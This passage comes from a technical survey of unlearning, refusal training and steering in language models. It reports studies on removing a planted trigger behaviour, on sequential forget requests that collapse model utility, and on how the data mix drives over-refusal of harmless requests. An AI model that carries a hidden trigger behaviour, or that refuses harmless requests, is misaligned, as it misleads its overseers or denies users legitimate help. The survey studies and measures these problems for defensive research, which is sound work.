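| 40 | 25% / 13% | 21% / 12% | 15% / 10% |
| 80 | 19% / 10% | 17% / 10% | 13% / 8% |

Before unlearning, the rates were 84% and 46%. The gains did not come at the expense of ordinary text, where performance hardly changed.

With 40 examples, doubling the weight on RapidUn's forget term cut the rate for known triggers from 15% to 13%, but raised perplexity on ordinary answers from 44.6 to 45.5. Doubling the number of examples instead also cut the rate to 13%, but raised perplexity only to 44.7.

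Some of the improvement may come from extra training, because every run lasted two epochs with one example per batch, so more data meant more training steps. Training drew three harmless examples for each unwanted one. If each epoch drew as many examples as the two sets contained together, the model trained on about 65 unwanted examples, counting repeats, when the unwanted set held ten, and about 100 when it held 80. That is about one and a half times as many, while the number of different examples rose eightfold. Variety therefore probably mattered more than the extra training, perhaps because ten examples can't cover all the trigger phrases.

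These results are consistent with those on WMDP, where accuracy was already close to the 25% floor with 30 documents, so more documents could hardly have lowered it. The planted behaviour left more room for improvement, since a model retrained on clean data responded to known triggers only 5% of the time.

### Different facts, same number of examples

When a developer enlarges a forget set, the number of examples and their content usually change together. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They wanted a model to forget 100 facts about Harry Potter characters that it could also infer from other facts. For example, a model that no longer recalls that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer it if it knows that Arthur Weasley is their father.

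Their method, DUMIC, looks for chains of facts that would allow such an inference and adds at least one fact from each chain it finds to the forget set. For Qwen3.5-27B, this increased the set from 100 examples to 236. To control for the number of examples, Wang and colleagues also expanded the plain set to 236 without adding the supporting facts, and trained on each set for five epochs.

They scored the results by how far unlearning broke or weakened the chains of supporting facts, with 1 meaning that it broke every chain.

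| Method | 100 target facts | Plain set expanded to 236 examples | 236 examples chosen by DUMIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.799 | 0.871 | 0.926 |
| Gradient ascent with retain data | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.936 |
| NPO | 0.794 | 0.893 | 0.926 |
| NPO with retain data | 0.555 | 0.716 | 0.883 |
| SimNPO | 0.806 | 0.869 | 0.905 |

Expanding the set improved every method, and choosing the supporting facts improved every method further. For NPO with retain data, the gains from these two steps were 0.161 and 0.167. The gain from expansion may come partly from longer training, because five epochs over 236 examples involve more than twice as many updates as five over 100. Only the comparison between the two sets of 236 keeps the number of examples and epochs fixed. Wang and colleagues do not say whether the expanded set repeated the target facts or reworded them.

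The better choice of facts also did more damage to nearby facts that the model should have kept. The share of questions about these facts to which the model still gave its original answer fell from 86% to 75% for gradient ascent and from 92% to 89% for NPO with retain data. The score also favours DUMIC somewhat, because it measures confidence in supporting facts and DUMIC trains the model to forget some of them. Still, two forget sets of the same size, used with the same settings, produced measurably different amounts of forgetting and damage.

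Adding targets had the opposite effect from adding examples. When Wang and colleagues increased the number of target facts from 50 to 200, DUMIC's average score fell from 0.99 to 0.73. They had ranked the targets by number of supporting chains, and they suspect that the search missed more of the chains for targets later in the ranking.

A larger forget set can also be less accurate. *Confess What You Know* (2026) built forget sets for TOFU's 20-author task without using the original 400 question-answer pairs. One set had 757 pairs. Filtering out invented information cut it to 300 pairs and brought it closer to the original facts, on a measure that counts both missing and incorrect facts. A developer training for a fixed number of epochs would have made about two and a half times as many updates with the less accurate, unfiltered set.

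### What redundant documents mean for benchmarks

The overlap calculation used earlier to explain gradient ascent also shows how 30 documents can stand in for 600. Suppose that training once on a document shifts the model's score for it by 1, and its score for every other document in the forget set by $s$. The shifts for documents inside and outside the 30-document subset are then:

| Training | Shift for a document in the subset | Shift for a document outside it |
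|---|---|---|
| One pass over all 600 | $1 + 599s$ | $1 + 599s$ |
| 20 passes over 30 | $20 + 580s$ | $600s$ |
| One pass over 30 | $1 + 29s$ | $30s$ |

With $s = 0.01$, a document outside the subset shifts by 7.0 when the model trains on everything, by 6.0 after 20 passes over the subset and by 0.3 after one pass. The subset contains nearly all the information needed, but the old number of epochs is too little training for the model to use it. With $s = 0.0001$, 20 passes over the subset shift an outside document by 0.06, compared with 1.06 for the full set, so extra training on the subset would not be enough. These numbers are illustrative, and RMU and NPO do not follow this simple rule exactly.

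Pal and colleagues suspect the same cause. They think WMDP and MUSE contain many related documents, and that small subsets would work much less well if the documents were independent. If so, the number of documents in a benchmark is a poor measure of how much a method has to remove. A developer who unlearned WMDP's 600 documents would have evidence that the method can remove one broad subject, which 30 documents can represent, but very little evidence that it can remove 600 separate hazards. Increasing the set from 30 to 600 documents would mostly test the effect of repetition and training length.

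TOFU is probably less redundant, since learning about one invented author reveals nothing about the next. Pal and colleagues left it out because they considered forget quality too insensitive for close comparisons. They also did not vary how closely the documents were related, so their explanation has not been tested directly. Researchers could test it by building several forget sets of 600 documents, ranging from a single subject to hundreds of unrelated ones, and measuring how small a subset works for each when the number of updates is the same.

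## Experiments in which removals accumulate

Removing 400 examples in ten batches of 40 can produce a different result from removing them all at once, even with the same method and settings. Each removal after the first starts from an already altered model, and the developer may no longer have the data from earlier removals.

Splitting a target set into several requests can also add training. In the five-request TOFU experiment of *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, each request covered 40 pairs and ran for ten epochs in batches of 32. Every epoch therefore needed a second batch for the last eight pairs, and the five requests took 100 updates in total. Removing all 200 pairs together would take 70 updates, and removing each pair in its own request would take 2,000. The extra updates matter because AdamW can move the weights about as far for eight examples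 as for 32. The learning rate also climbs back to its peak at each request.

Similar requests cause another problem because they make the model forget the content they share more than once. NPO should limit this, since its push to forget fades as an answer becomes less likely than it was under a frozen copy of the model, but how well this works depends on which version the developer freezes. Suppose earlier removals have lowered the typical probability of each token in a 30-token answer from 0.9 to 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, NPO starts at about 29% of its full push if the frozen copy is the original model, and at full strength if it is the latest model.

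The model may also recover data it was made to forget earlier, for example if training on the retain set restores something that data shares with the retain set. The five-request experiment found little sign of this. It measured average forgetting over all requests so far, and with the ordinary methods the model's answers generally overlapped less with the forgotten answers after the last request than after the first. The model could still have recovered the data from a single request without this showing in the average.

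### A weight that passed the first request

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) gives the clearest example of a setting that worked once and then failed. Tang and Khanna added a contrastive term to the SimNPO loss. This term trains the model to represent each forget example much like a slightly altered version of itself and unlike the retain examples. The *contrastive weight* sets how much the term counts in the loss.

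The experiment applied MUSE's four-part sustainability test to a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The table shows how well the model could still answer questions about the articles it was meant to retain.

| Method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Change from request 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO alone | 0.475 | 0.406 | 0.414 | 0.298 | −37.1% |
| Contrastive weight 0.3 | 0.473 | 0.415 | 0.103 | 0.061 | −87.2% |
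| Contrastive weight 1 | 0.423 | 0.405 | 0.441 | 0.410 | −3.0% |

After one request, a developer would have had good reason to choose a weight of 0.3, because it preserved as much knowledge as SimNPO alone and more than a weight of 1. After two requests, it preserved slightly more than either. After the third, the model using this weight had lost most of the knowledge it was meant to keep.

Other tests with a single removal also favoured the lower weight. On TOFU, with a three-billion-parameter Llama, a weight of 0.3 gave more coherent answers to forgotten questions than a weight of 1 and made the forgotten material harder to relearn. Its overall score was only slightly lower, at 0.766 compared with 0.785. When Tang and Khanna combined the contrastive term with GradDiff on MUSE News, a weight of 0.3 left retained knowledge at 0.466, almost the same as without the term, while a weight of 1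 reduced it to 0.410. The lower weight also brought the privacy-leakage score much closer to zero. Tang and Khanna suggest 0.2 to 0.3 where coherent answers or privacy matter more than thorough forgetting, but consider 1 necessary for repeated removal requests.

The higher weight on the contrastive term was stable partly because it removed less with successive requests. Its forgetting score fell from 0.839 after the first request to 0.604 after the fourth, while the score for SimNPO alone rose from 0.556 to 1.000. A score combining forgetting and retention was similar for the two, at 0.489 with the contrastive term and 0.460 without it.

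Tang and Khanna conclude that weakening the contrastive term makes the loss of knowledge worse, yet leaving it out did less damage than giving it a weight of 0.3. Training may be unstable at that weight, or the run may have been unlucky, since they report only one sequence for each setting. Finding where the safe range begins would require more weights and several seeds. In either case, testing on one request did not reveal the collapse.

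Other methods have failed on the same sequence of news articles. In the original MUSE experiments, utility tended to fall with successive requests. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues later tried PDU, which had preserved utility at all three forget-set sizes on TOFU. Its combined score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two steps, while BLADE remained stable over all four steps. BLADE raises its retain weight quickly when the model does worse on the retain set and lowers it slowly afterwards, whereas PDU uses the same rule for both changes. This difference may explain why BLADE was more stable under repeated removals.

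### Hundreds of small requests

*FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer sequences. On Llama-3-8B, a single removal by gradient ascent had little effect on retained knowledge, but accuracy declined rapidly within 25 successive removal requests. Further experiments used up to 300 requests on that model and on the larger Qwen3-14B.

The targets came from 600 texts written by GPT-4o, covering personal information, copyright and harmful content such as rumours. Some of these texts served as the retain set, so the average request contained fewer than two texts. The total amount to forget was therefore modest, but the number of separate removals made the test demanding.

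The next table compares performance on retained material with that of a model that never learned the forget set. A score of 1 means the two match, and 0.6 means they differ by 40%. ALKN is a method designed for sequences, and FIT is Xu and colleagues' new method. The KL penalty keeps the model's output probabilities on retained text close to those of an earlier version.

| Method | Llama-3-8B after 60 / 180 / 300 requests | Qwen3-14B after 60 / 180 / 300 requests |
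|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.01 / 0.14 / 0.48 | 0.85 / 0.62 / 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.28 / 0.13 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.48 / 0.40 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 0.68 / 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.74 / 0.65 / 0.60 |
| ALKN | 0.80 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.75 / 0.71 |
| FIT | 0.88 / 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.72 / 0.78 |

The larger model lasted longer under gradient ascent but still collapsed by 180 requests, so a method that works on a bigger model for the first few dozen requests may still fail later. The measured damage also depends on the benchmark. After 300 requests, NPO had reduced Llama's score on retained material to 0.09, but the model still answered 58% of MMLU's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 66% for the reference model.

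Damage does not always increase steadily. Gradient ascent with retain training had almost destroyed Llama's retained knowledge after 60 requests, but the score recovered to 0.48 by the end. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* had a three-billion-parameter Llama forget 20 real people in five groups. Under gradient ascent with a retain term, utility was 0.482 after the third request, 0.004 after the fourth and 0.366 after the fifth. Testing only at the end would have missed the collapse after the fourth request.

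FIT adjusts its unlearning settings for each request. It skips passages that closely resemble earlier ones, unless leaving them out would noticeably change the model's loss on the request. It then measures how sensitive that loss is to the text, and uses an aggressive unlearning method if the sensitivity is low or a cautious one if it is high. It updates only the quarter of the layers that seem most relevant.

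Choosing the method for each request mattered most in FIT. Without that step, its score on Llama was 0.82 after 60 requests but dropped to 0.49 after 120 and 0.10 after 180. Success after 60 removals therefore did not show that a fixed method would still work after 120.

### Why later removals do more harm

*Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) separates two causes of declining utility. In *accumulative decline*, the damage from each removal adds up. In *cascading degradation*, earlier removals make later ones more harmful, because the model has already partly forgotten the next target but the developer still applies unlearning at full strength.

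Gradient ascent is especially prone to the second problem because its push grows as an example's probability falls. If the original model gives an answer a probability of 0.9, the push starts at 0.1. If earlier removals have lowered the probability to 0.5, the push starts at 0.5, five times as strong. Under AdamW, this barely increases the size of the update, but the forget term makes up more of it and the retain term less.

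Wuerkaixi and colleagues proved that, for a logistic classifier with two related forget sets, removing the second set moves the model further if the first has already been removed. In their bound, the extra movement grows in proportion to the number of updates. This growth can't continue indefinitely because the push toward forgetting has a maximum of 1. Once the models with and without the first removal have both forgotten the second set, they move at nearly the same rate.

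They also measured the effect on TOFU, using NPO with a retain term and five requests of four authors each. Before each later removal, the model already gave the answers to be removed a lower probability than the original model had. They then compared the sequence with separate removals that each started from the original model, adjusting the learning rates so that forgetting was about equal in both. The model lost more utility per request in the sequence, and the difference grew. Some of that growth may come from the utility score, a harmonic mean that falls faster as its weakest component approaches zero.

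Removals seem to do more damage when consecutive requests are similar. When Wuerkaixi and colleagues alternated between removing news articles and Harry Potter books, the first switch from news to Harry Potter did less harm than removing two Harry Potter books in a row. Returning to news then badly damaged the models that used ordinary methods. This fits cascading degradation, but the models had already been through two removals, so accumulated damage could explain part of it.

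The results for FIT suggest that repetition is only part of the problem. Without the filter for similar passages, its score after 300 requests on Llama was 0.63 instead of 0.71. Using a fixed method lowered the score much more. However, a real stream of requests might contain more repetition than these generated texts.

### Smaller steps and protected directions

The simplest remedy is to lower the learning rate for later removals. Wuerkaixi and colleagues found that at a constant learning rate, most ordinary methods made the model forget too much by the second or third request, so they halved the rate after each one. If the requests are the same size, the sum of the learning rates over all training steps stays below twice the sum for the first request, however many follow. This limits how far the weights can move, but the tenth request gets only 1/512 of the original rate, which is probably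 too little to remove anything new.

Even with halving, NPO with a retain term lowered the utility of Phi-1.5, a small language model, from 0.52 to 0.18 over five requests on TOFU. Wuerkaixi and colleagues' method, ALKN, ended at 0.45. It trains a copy of the model further on the target data, then subtracts most of the resulting change from the original weights. It trains less strongly on text that the model has partly forgotten, and tends to change weights that earlier removals left alone.

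ALKN did much worse in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*. On a one-billion-parameter Llama, utility fell from 0.534 after the first request to 0.018 after the third. The models and request sizes differed, but how the settings were chosen may also have contributed. The chosen settings were those with the highest harmonic mean of utility and forget quality after the last request. Because forget quality can be tiny, a ruined model with a utility of 0.004 and a forget quality of 0.1 would score 0.008, while a useful model with a utility of 0.5 and a forget quality of 0.001 would score only 0.002. The rule could therefore have selected settings that caused collapse.

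The same work proposes protecting earlier removals by restricting which changes later ones can make. Consider one layer with weights $W$, which turns an input $x$ into $Wx$. After each request, the method, called COP, stores the main directions of the layer's inputs on the forgotten examples as the columns of a matrix $V$. At the next request, it replaces the gradient $G$ with

$$\tilde G = G\,(I - VV^\top)$$

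If an input $x$ lies entirely within the stored directions, then $\tilde G x = 0$, so a plain gradient step doesn't change the layer's response to it. The projection also applies to the retain gradient, so retain training can't restore the forgotten material through those directions.

The next table shows model utility for the one-billion-parameter Llama over the five TOFU requests. Utility was 0.599 before the first request. All methods included a retain term. The last method trains the model to answer "I don't know".

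| Method | Without COP, after requests 1 / 3 / 5 | With COP, after requests 1 / 3 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.524 / 0.288 / 0.159 | 0.526 / 0.493 / 0.461 |
| NPO | 0.584 / 0.535 / 0.496 | 0.575 / 0.560 / 0.532 |
| SimNPO | 0.537 / 0.470 / 0.463 | 0.535 / 0.525 / 0.517 |
| "I don't know" training | 0.562 / 0.040 / 0.037 | 0.499 / 0.483 / 0.465 |

A check after one request would also have been reassuring for "I don't know" training. The comparison in that row is not entirely fair, because the two versions probably used different settings. COP has nothing to protect during the first request, yet the results after it already differ (0.562 and 0.499). The three-billion-parameter Llama gives better evidence that the projection itself prevented the collapse. The two versions were almost equal after the first request, at 0.634 and 0.635, but ended at 0.056 without the projection and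 0.477 with it.

COP's protection is only approximate because it stores a limited number of directions and AdamW alters the update after the projection. The experiments used one seed and did not try to recover the forgotten material. With gradient ascent on the smaller model, COP also left more of the material meant to be forgotten intact. Given the preceding words, the model still predicted 63% of the tokens in those answers, compared with 30% without COP, though the model without COP was badly damaged.

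Each request also uses up some of the directions in which a layer can still change. The main experiments allowed up to 256 new directions per layer for each request. If every request used its full allowance, a layer with 3,072 inputs would have none left after 12 requests and could no longer change. Storing fewer directions per request would leave room for more requests, but on TOFU it also preserved less utility. The number of directions is therefore another setting that depends on how many removals the developer expects.

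### Starting again from the original model

A developer can return to the original model and remove all past and present targets together, which avoids building on a model damaged by earlier removals. Wuerkaixi and colleagues compared this with sequential removal on TOFU, again matching the amount of forgetting. Utility declined mildly with joint removal and much more sharply with sequential removal.

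The cost rises quickly if every new request triggers a fresh start. For $K$ requests of equal size, the developer processes

$$1 + 2 + \cdots + K = \frac{K(K+1)}{2}$$

requests' worth of data instead of $K$. Ten requests cost as much as 55, and 100 cost as much as 5,050. Collecting several requests before starting again reduces the cost, if legal deadlines allow it. The developer must also keep the original model and all the data to be forgotten, which may conflict with a privacy request. And the joint forget set keeps growing, so its settings need the same checks as any single removal of a larger set.

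Removing classes jointly can work worse than removing them one at a time. SSD's cutoff on the importance ratio kept it from removing five CIFAR-10 classes at once, but the same cutoff can still work for one class at a time. Abdul Muizz and colleagues also removed five image classes in sequence with SSD and UnAct, and the better method depended on the dataset.

### An ordinary method that stayed stable

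Sequential removal does not always ruin a model, even without a method designed for it. *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (Klochkov, 2025) replaced MUSE's small retain set with samples from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with just under a billion tokens. Ordinary NPO with a KL penalty on this text and a new method that updates its reference model gradually both handled the four successive News requests well.

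The results for a single removal help explain why. NPO with the web text left a retained-knowledge score of 50, down from 55 before unlearning. In the original MUSE experiments, the methods that used a retain term and had not collapsed scored between 27 and 45. Accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions, which test general knowledge, fell only from 40% to 39%. A broad sample of text probably protects abilities that a few hundred news articles don't exercise.

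Two other differences may have contributed. First, Klochkov stopped training once the model could reproduce the forgotten articles no better than a retrained model, which limits unnecessary updates. Second, the removal was incomplete, and removing less knowledge reduces the opportunity for harm. The model could no longer recite the articles, but its score on questions about their contents fell only from 64 to 51, while a retrained model scored 33.

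The KL penalty alone is not enough. In Xu and colleagues' 300-request experiment, the penalty kept NPO at 0.60 on both models, but gradient ascent with the same kind of penalty ended at zero on both.

### Longer sequences in model editing

Researchers have studied much longer sequences in model editing, which changes individual facts by calculating a small adjustment to a few weight matrices. An edit is usually meant to replace an answer rather than remove it, so the results do not transfer directly to unlearning. But as in repeated unlearning, each edit starts from a model that earlier edits have altered.

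*Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, 2024) tested two widely used editing methods, ROME and MEMIT. As edits accumulated, the models became harder to edit, lost earlier edits and did worse on other tasks. The decline was gradual at first and then abrupt. A developer who extrapolated from the gradual phase would have overestimated how many edits the model could take.

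Some of the sudden failures came from faulty code. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) traced ROME's most destructive edits to an inconsistency in its implementation. With a corrected version, they no longer saw the model collapse during long sequences of edits. A collapse after many removals may therefore come from a faulty implementation, a bad setting or a fundamental limit.

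In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 4,096 edits to Llama 3, either all at once or in a series of batches. For the same total number of edits, very large batches could do more damage than smaller ones applied in sequence. The best batch size for editing was therefore between one fact and all of them, so intermediate sizes are worth testing in unlearning too.

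Later methods allow many more sequential edits. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found that repeated editing made the altered weight matrices grow disproportionately large and overfitted the model to the edited facts. Stopping each edit earlier and limiting matrix growth allowed 10,000 sequential edits without reducing performance on other tasks.

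## Refusal training and steering with more examples or more targets

Developers also tune refusal training and steering on small target sets, but researchers know less about what happens to those settings when the set grows. Several groups have run the same unlearning methods on TOFU's three forget sets, but refusal experiments have no such common series. Each uses its own training data and test prompts, and most use models of 13 billion parameters or fewer and at most a few thousand safety examples. The most direct test of how much data steering needs measured the steering vectors, not the behaviour they produce.

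### Refusals as a share of the training mix

An unlearning method usually has a retain weight that the developer sets by hand. In refusal training, the make-up of the data does much the same job. Suppose the data contain $R$ refusals and $G$ other examples, and every example counts equally. The average loss is then

$$L = \frac{R\,L_{\text{refuse}} + G\,L_{\text{other}}}{R+G}$$

With AdamW, scaling the whole loss has almost no effect, so training on this mix amounts to minimising $L_{\text{refuse}} + \frac{G}{R}L_{\text{other}}$. The number of other examples per refusal, $G/R$, acts as the retain weight. A developer who adds refusals without adding other examples therefore lowers the retain weight, even if no setting changes.

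In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on each mix. Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples were enough to make the model's answers much less harmful. With 2,000, the model gave over-cautious answers to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that sounded dangerous, such as a question about where to shoot a photo.

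Across these runs, $G/R$ fell from 200 to 10, while the number of updates over four epochs, in batches of 128, rose only from about 628 to 688. So the balance of the data changed far more than the amount of training. The over-caution did not show up in general ability, since accuracy on BoolQ, a reading test, was 76.9% with 100 safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000. Refusal training gives the model a fixed text to imitate, whereas gradient ascent can keep raising the loss without limit. That is probably why too much refusal training made the model over-cautious rather than incoherent.

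Later work measured what happens between too few refusals and too many. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, added 50 to 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones and fine-tuned Llama 2 for three epochs. They then tested the model on disguised harmful requests. Without safety examples, about 58% of its responses were unsafe. For the last column, they selected the safety examples more carefully, using only clear refusals and spreading them evenly over categories of harm.

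| Safety examples | Other examples per safety example | Unsafe responses, random selection | Unsafe responses, careful selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 200 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 250 | 80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 40 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

With random selection, the first 200 extra examples cut the rate of unsafe responses by 36 percentage points, and the next 750 cut it by only 7. Over-refusal kept rising with the number of examples, even after a few hundred, when the safety gains had become small. With 100 examples, careful selection gave an unsafe response rate about 7 points lower than random selection did, but with 1,000 the difference was less than one point.

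The right number of examples also depends on the model. Going from 50 to 100 random examples cut a harmfulness score by 14% on Llama 3 and by 40% on Mistral. Pham and colleagues always drew examples from the same harm categories, so their results don't show how many a new category would need.

### When the refusals grow and the rest does not

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes refusal training for Manacá, a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. The developers expanded their harmful prompts from 50 to 465, which produced 1,539 refusals, but kept the general-purpose examples at 200, so general data fell from about 49% of the mix to 11%. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50% of the harmless test requests. Raising the general examples to 1,700 reduced it to 23.5%, and adding helpful answers to sensitive but legitimate requests, such as how to support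 a friend in crisis, reduced it to 11.8%.

In a more controlled follow-up test, they held the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed and varied the share of general data in steps of ten percentage points. The table shows the results of four of the six runs as counts of test requests.

| General data in the mix | Harmful requests refused, out of 16 | Harmless requests refused, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
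| 10% | 16 | 11 |
| 40% | 15 | 3 |
| 50% | 14 | 2 |
| 60% | 15 | 4 |

The fall from 11 wrongly refused requests to 3 is probably real. The lower three rows differ by only one or two requests, which is too little to show which share is best, and each row comes from one training run. The runs also differed in length. Raising the share of general examples from 10% to 60% meant adding about 2,500 of them, so the last run trained for more than twice as long as the first.

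Menezes and colleagues tested their final model, whose training data was 48% general, on more requests. It refused 97% of 218 harmful requests and 9% of 184 harmless ones. Developers who add refusals also need to add general data. Keeping general data at 40% of the training set takes about 1,200 general examples with 1,539 refusals, and about 2,200 if the refusals double.

But the ratio that worked for Manacá can't serve as a rule for other models. At 40% general data, Manacá had about one other example per refusal. LLaMA mishandled more than half of its harmless prompts even with ten other examples per safety example. Differences in the test prompts and models account for some of this. The content of the other examples probably matters too, because Manacá's included harmless requests on sensitive subjects, where the model has to learn which requests to refuse.

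*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives better evidence for that last explanation. It compared training on harmful adversarial prompts alone with training on the same prompts plus an equal number of harmless ones written in the same adversarial style. Adding the harmless prompts reduced an eight-billion-parameter model's refusals of harmless prompts that looked like attacks from 74–84% to 30–51%. It also increased successful attacks, from 2.1% to 5.1% when the harmful prompts were the hardest available and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were selected at random. A three-billion-parameter model trained on the same data mix showed the same trade-off but still refused 52–72% of the harmless lookalikes.

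A developer can also search over the amounts of safety data and of data meant to reduce over-refusal. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) tried three amounts of the first, from 1,000 to 1,400 examples, with five amounts of the second, from 600 to 1,400. All runs used the same training hyperparameters, and 1,200 examples of each type gave the best balance under those settings. The sweep doesn't show which settings would suit a developer whose safety data have already grown to 5,000 examples.

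### What more safety data can and cannot change

More safety data doesn't always reduce harmful responses. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety examples while fine-tuning three models on school mathematics. Safer models generally refused more harmless requests, as in other studies. A small share of examples from one safety dataset, Aegis, sharply reduced successful attacks, but a larger share sometimes increased them again. *DataRx* attributes this increase to the model overfitting to examples that covered too few kinds of risk. If so, a developer who sees successful attacks increase should look for kinds of risk missing from the safety data before changing the learning rate.

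Some conclusions hold when the number of examples changes. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared three kinds of safety response: a bare refusal, an explanation of the danger, and both together. Explanations alone caused the fewest false refusals with 256 safety examples, and the ranking was the same with 512, 1,024 and 2,048. A test with 256 examples was therefore enough to choose the kind of response, although the best learning rate or mixing ratio may still have changed.

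The style of the responses can affect false refusals even when the number of examples stays the same. In *Think Before Refusal* (2025), a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 refused fewer harmless requests when a larger share of its safety examples included a reflection on whether the request was harmful. Safety and general performance held steady.

This makes it risky to borrow a ratio from other work. *FalseReject* (2025) adopted an earlier mix of 90% general and 10% safety data, using about 12,000 general examples and 1,300 safety examples. The LLaMA run that produced so much over-refusal had nearly the same proportion. However, the safety examples in *FalseReject* are meant to reduce over-refusal, so including 10% of them serves a different purpose from including 10% bare refusals.

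According to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI used refusal training for o3 but trained GPT-5 Thinking to give "safe completions", which are judged by whether the answer itself is safe. The controlled comparison of the two approaches used the same amount of safety training for each, so it doesn't show how either would respond to more training.

### Refusal rules that accumulate

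A developer can also make a model refuse by giving it written rules instead of changing its weights. ICCU (in-context continual unlearning), which Pan and Wang introduced in *ICCU* (2026), turns each removal request into a few rules. It groups the forget examples by meaning, and a language model writes one rule for each group that describes which questions to refuse. ICCU then stores each rule with the centre of its group and discards the examples.

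Each incoming question goes through two checks. The first, a gate, measures the distance between the question and the nearest stored centre,

$$d(q) = 1 - \max_{c}\,\langle e_q, c\rangle$$

where $e_q$ is a numerical representation of the question and $c$ runs over the centres, all scaled to length 1. If $d(q)$ is above a threshold $\tau$, the model answers normally. Otherwise a language model reads the three nearest rules and decides whether any of them applies.

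For each request, Pan and Wang find the distance that would let 95% of its forget examples through to the second check, and they set the threshold $\tau$ to the largest such distance so far. New requests never lower $\tau$ and new centres never increase $d(q)$, so a question that has reached the second check will always reach it. As requests accumulate, a growing number of harmless questions reach it too. A single request with loosely related examples can raise $\tau$ and let more questions through on every topic.

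In ICCU's longest test, 20 requests each covered five invented TOFU authors, and the store grew to 400 rules. The refusal rate on any earlier request changed by at most two percentage points, while refusals on 100 authors that ICCU should have left alone rose from 2% to 5%. That increase is small for 20 requests, but it more than doubled the rate of wrong refusals, which users would notice in a service with mostly harmless traffic.

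The kind of rule seems to matter more than the number of rules. Llama 3 refused 1.9% of MMLU's general-knowledge questions with only the biosecurity rules, 1.3% with only the chemistry rules, and 3.0% with only the cybersecurity rules. With all three sets it refused 3.1%, hardly more than with cybersecurity alone. When the gate was removed and every question went to the rules, it refused 27.4%, so a language model reading rules is not selective enough without the gate.

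These tests slightly overstate how well ICCU works, because its rules came from the same benchmark questions used to test them. Results were similar on paraphrased TOFU questions, which suggests that the rules cover the subject and not just the wording. In Chinese, though, ICCU refused about 28–32% of the questions it should have answered. A developer who checked a growing list of rules only in English would have missed these refusals. As with GUARD-IT, the knowledge remains in the model's weights.

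### How many examples a steering vector needs

Steering data usually come in pairs. Each pair has the same question $x_i$, once with an answer $y_i^+$ that shows the behaviour and once with an answer $y_i^-$ that doesn't. With $n$ pairs, and $a$ standing for the activation at the chosen layer, the steering vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\right]$$

To strengthen refusal, a developer would use pairs of answers to harmful requests, one refusing and one complying, and add the resulting vector to the model's activations. At a strength $\alpha$ of 1, this moves the average activation for the unwanted answers exactly to the average for the wanted ones.

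*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested seven steering strengths $\alpha$ from −1.5 to 1.5. It measured how much the model preferred the answer showing the behaviour at each strength, and used the slope of a line fitted to these points to summarise how well the vector worked. A developer can choose $\alpha$ from such a curve, but also has to check that the generated text stays coherent.

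More pairs give a better estimate of $v$. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested how quickly the estimate converges, using 36 behaviours and a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs and compared it with vectors computed from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For most behaviours, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150.

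A simple model of sampling error explains these numbers. Treat each pair's difference as a shared part $\mu$ plus an individual deviation, independent of the others, and let $r$ be the average squared length of the deviations divided by the squared length of $\mu$. Averaging $n$ pairs divides the squared deviation by $n$. What remains is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$, because activations have thousands of dimensions, so the similarity between $v$ and $\mu$ is about

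$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r/n}}$$

Braun's subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference vector, which makes them look slightly better than they are. Allowing for the shared pairs, the expected similarity to the reference is $\sqrt{(1 + r/500)/(1 + r/n)}$. With $r = 25$, the two formulas give:

| Pairs | Similarity to the true average direction | Similarity to the 500-pair vector |
|---|---|---|
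| 10 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| 150 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 1 |

The last column is close to Braun's thresholds, so $r = 25$ is a reasonable guess for the slower of those behaviours. At that value, a vector from ten pairs would be mostly noise, and going from 150 pairs to 500 would still improve it a little.

### A stable direction does not fix the strength

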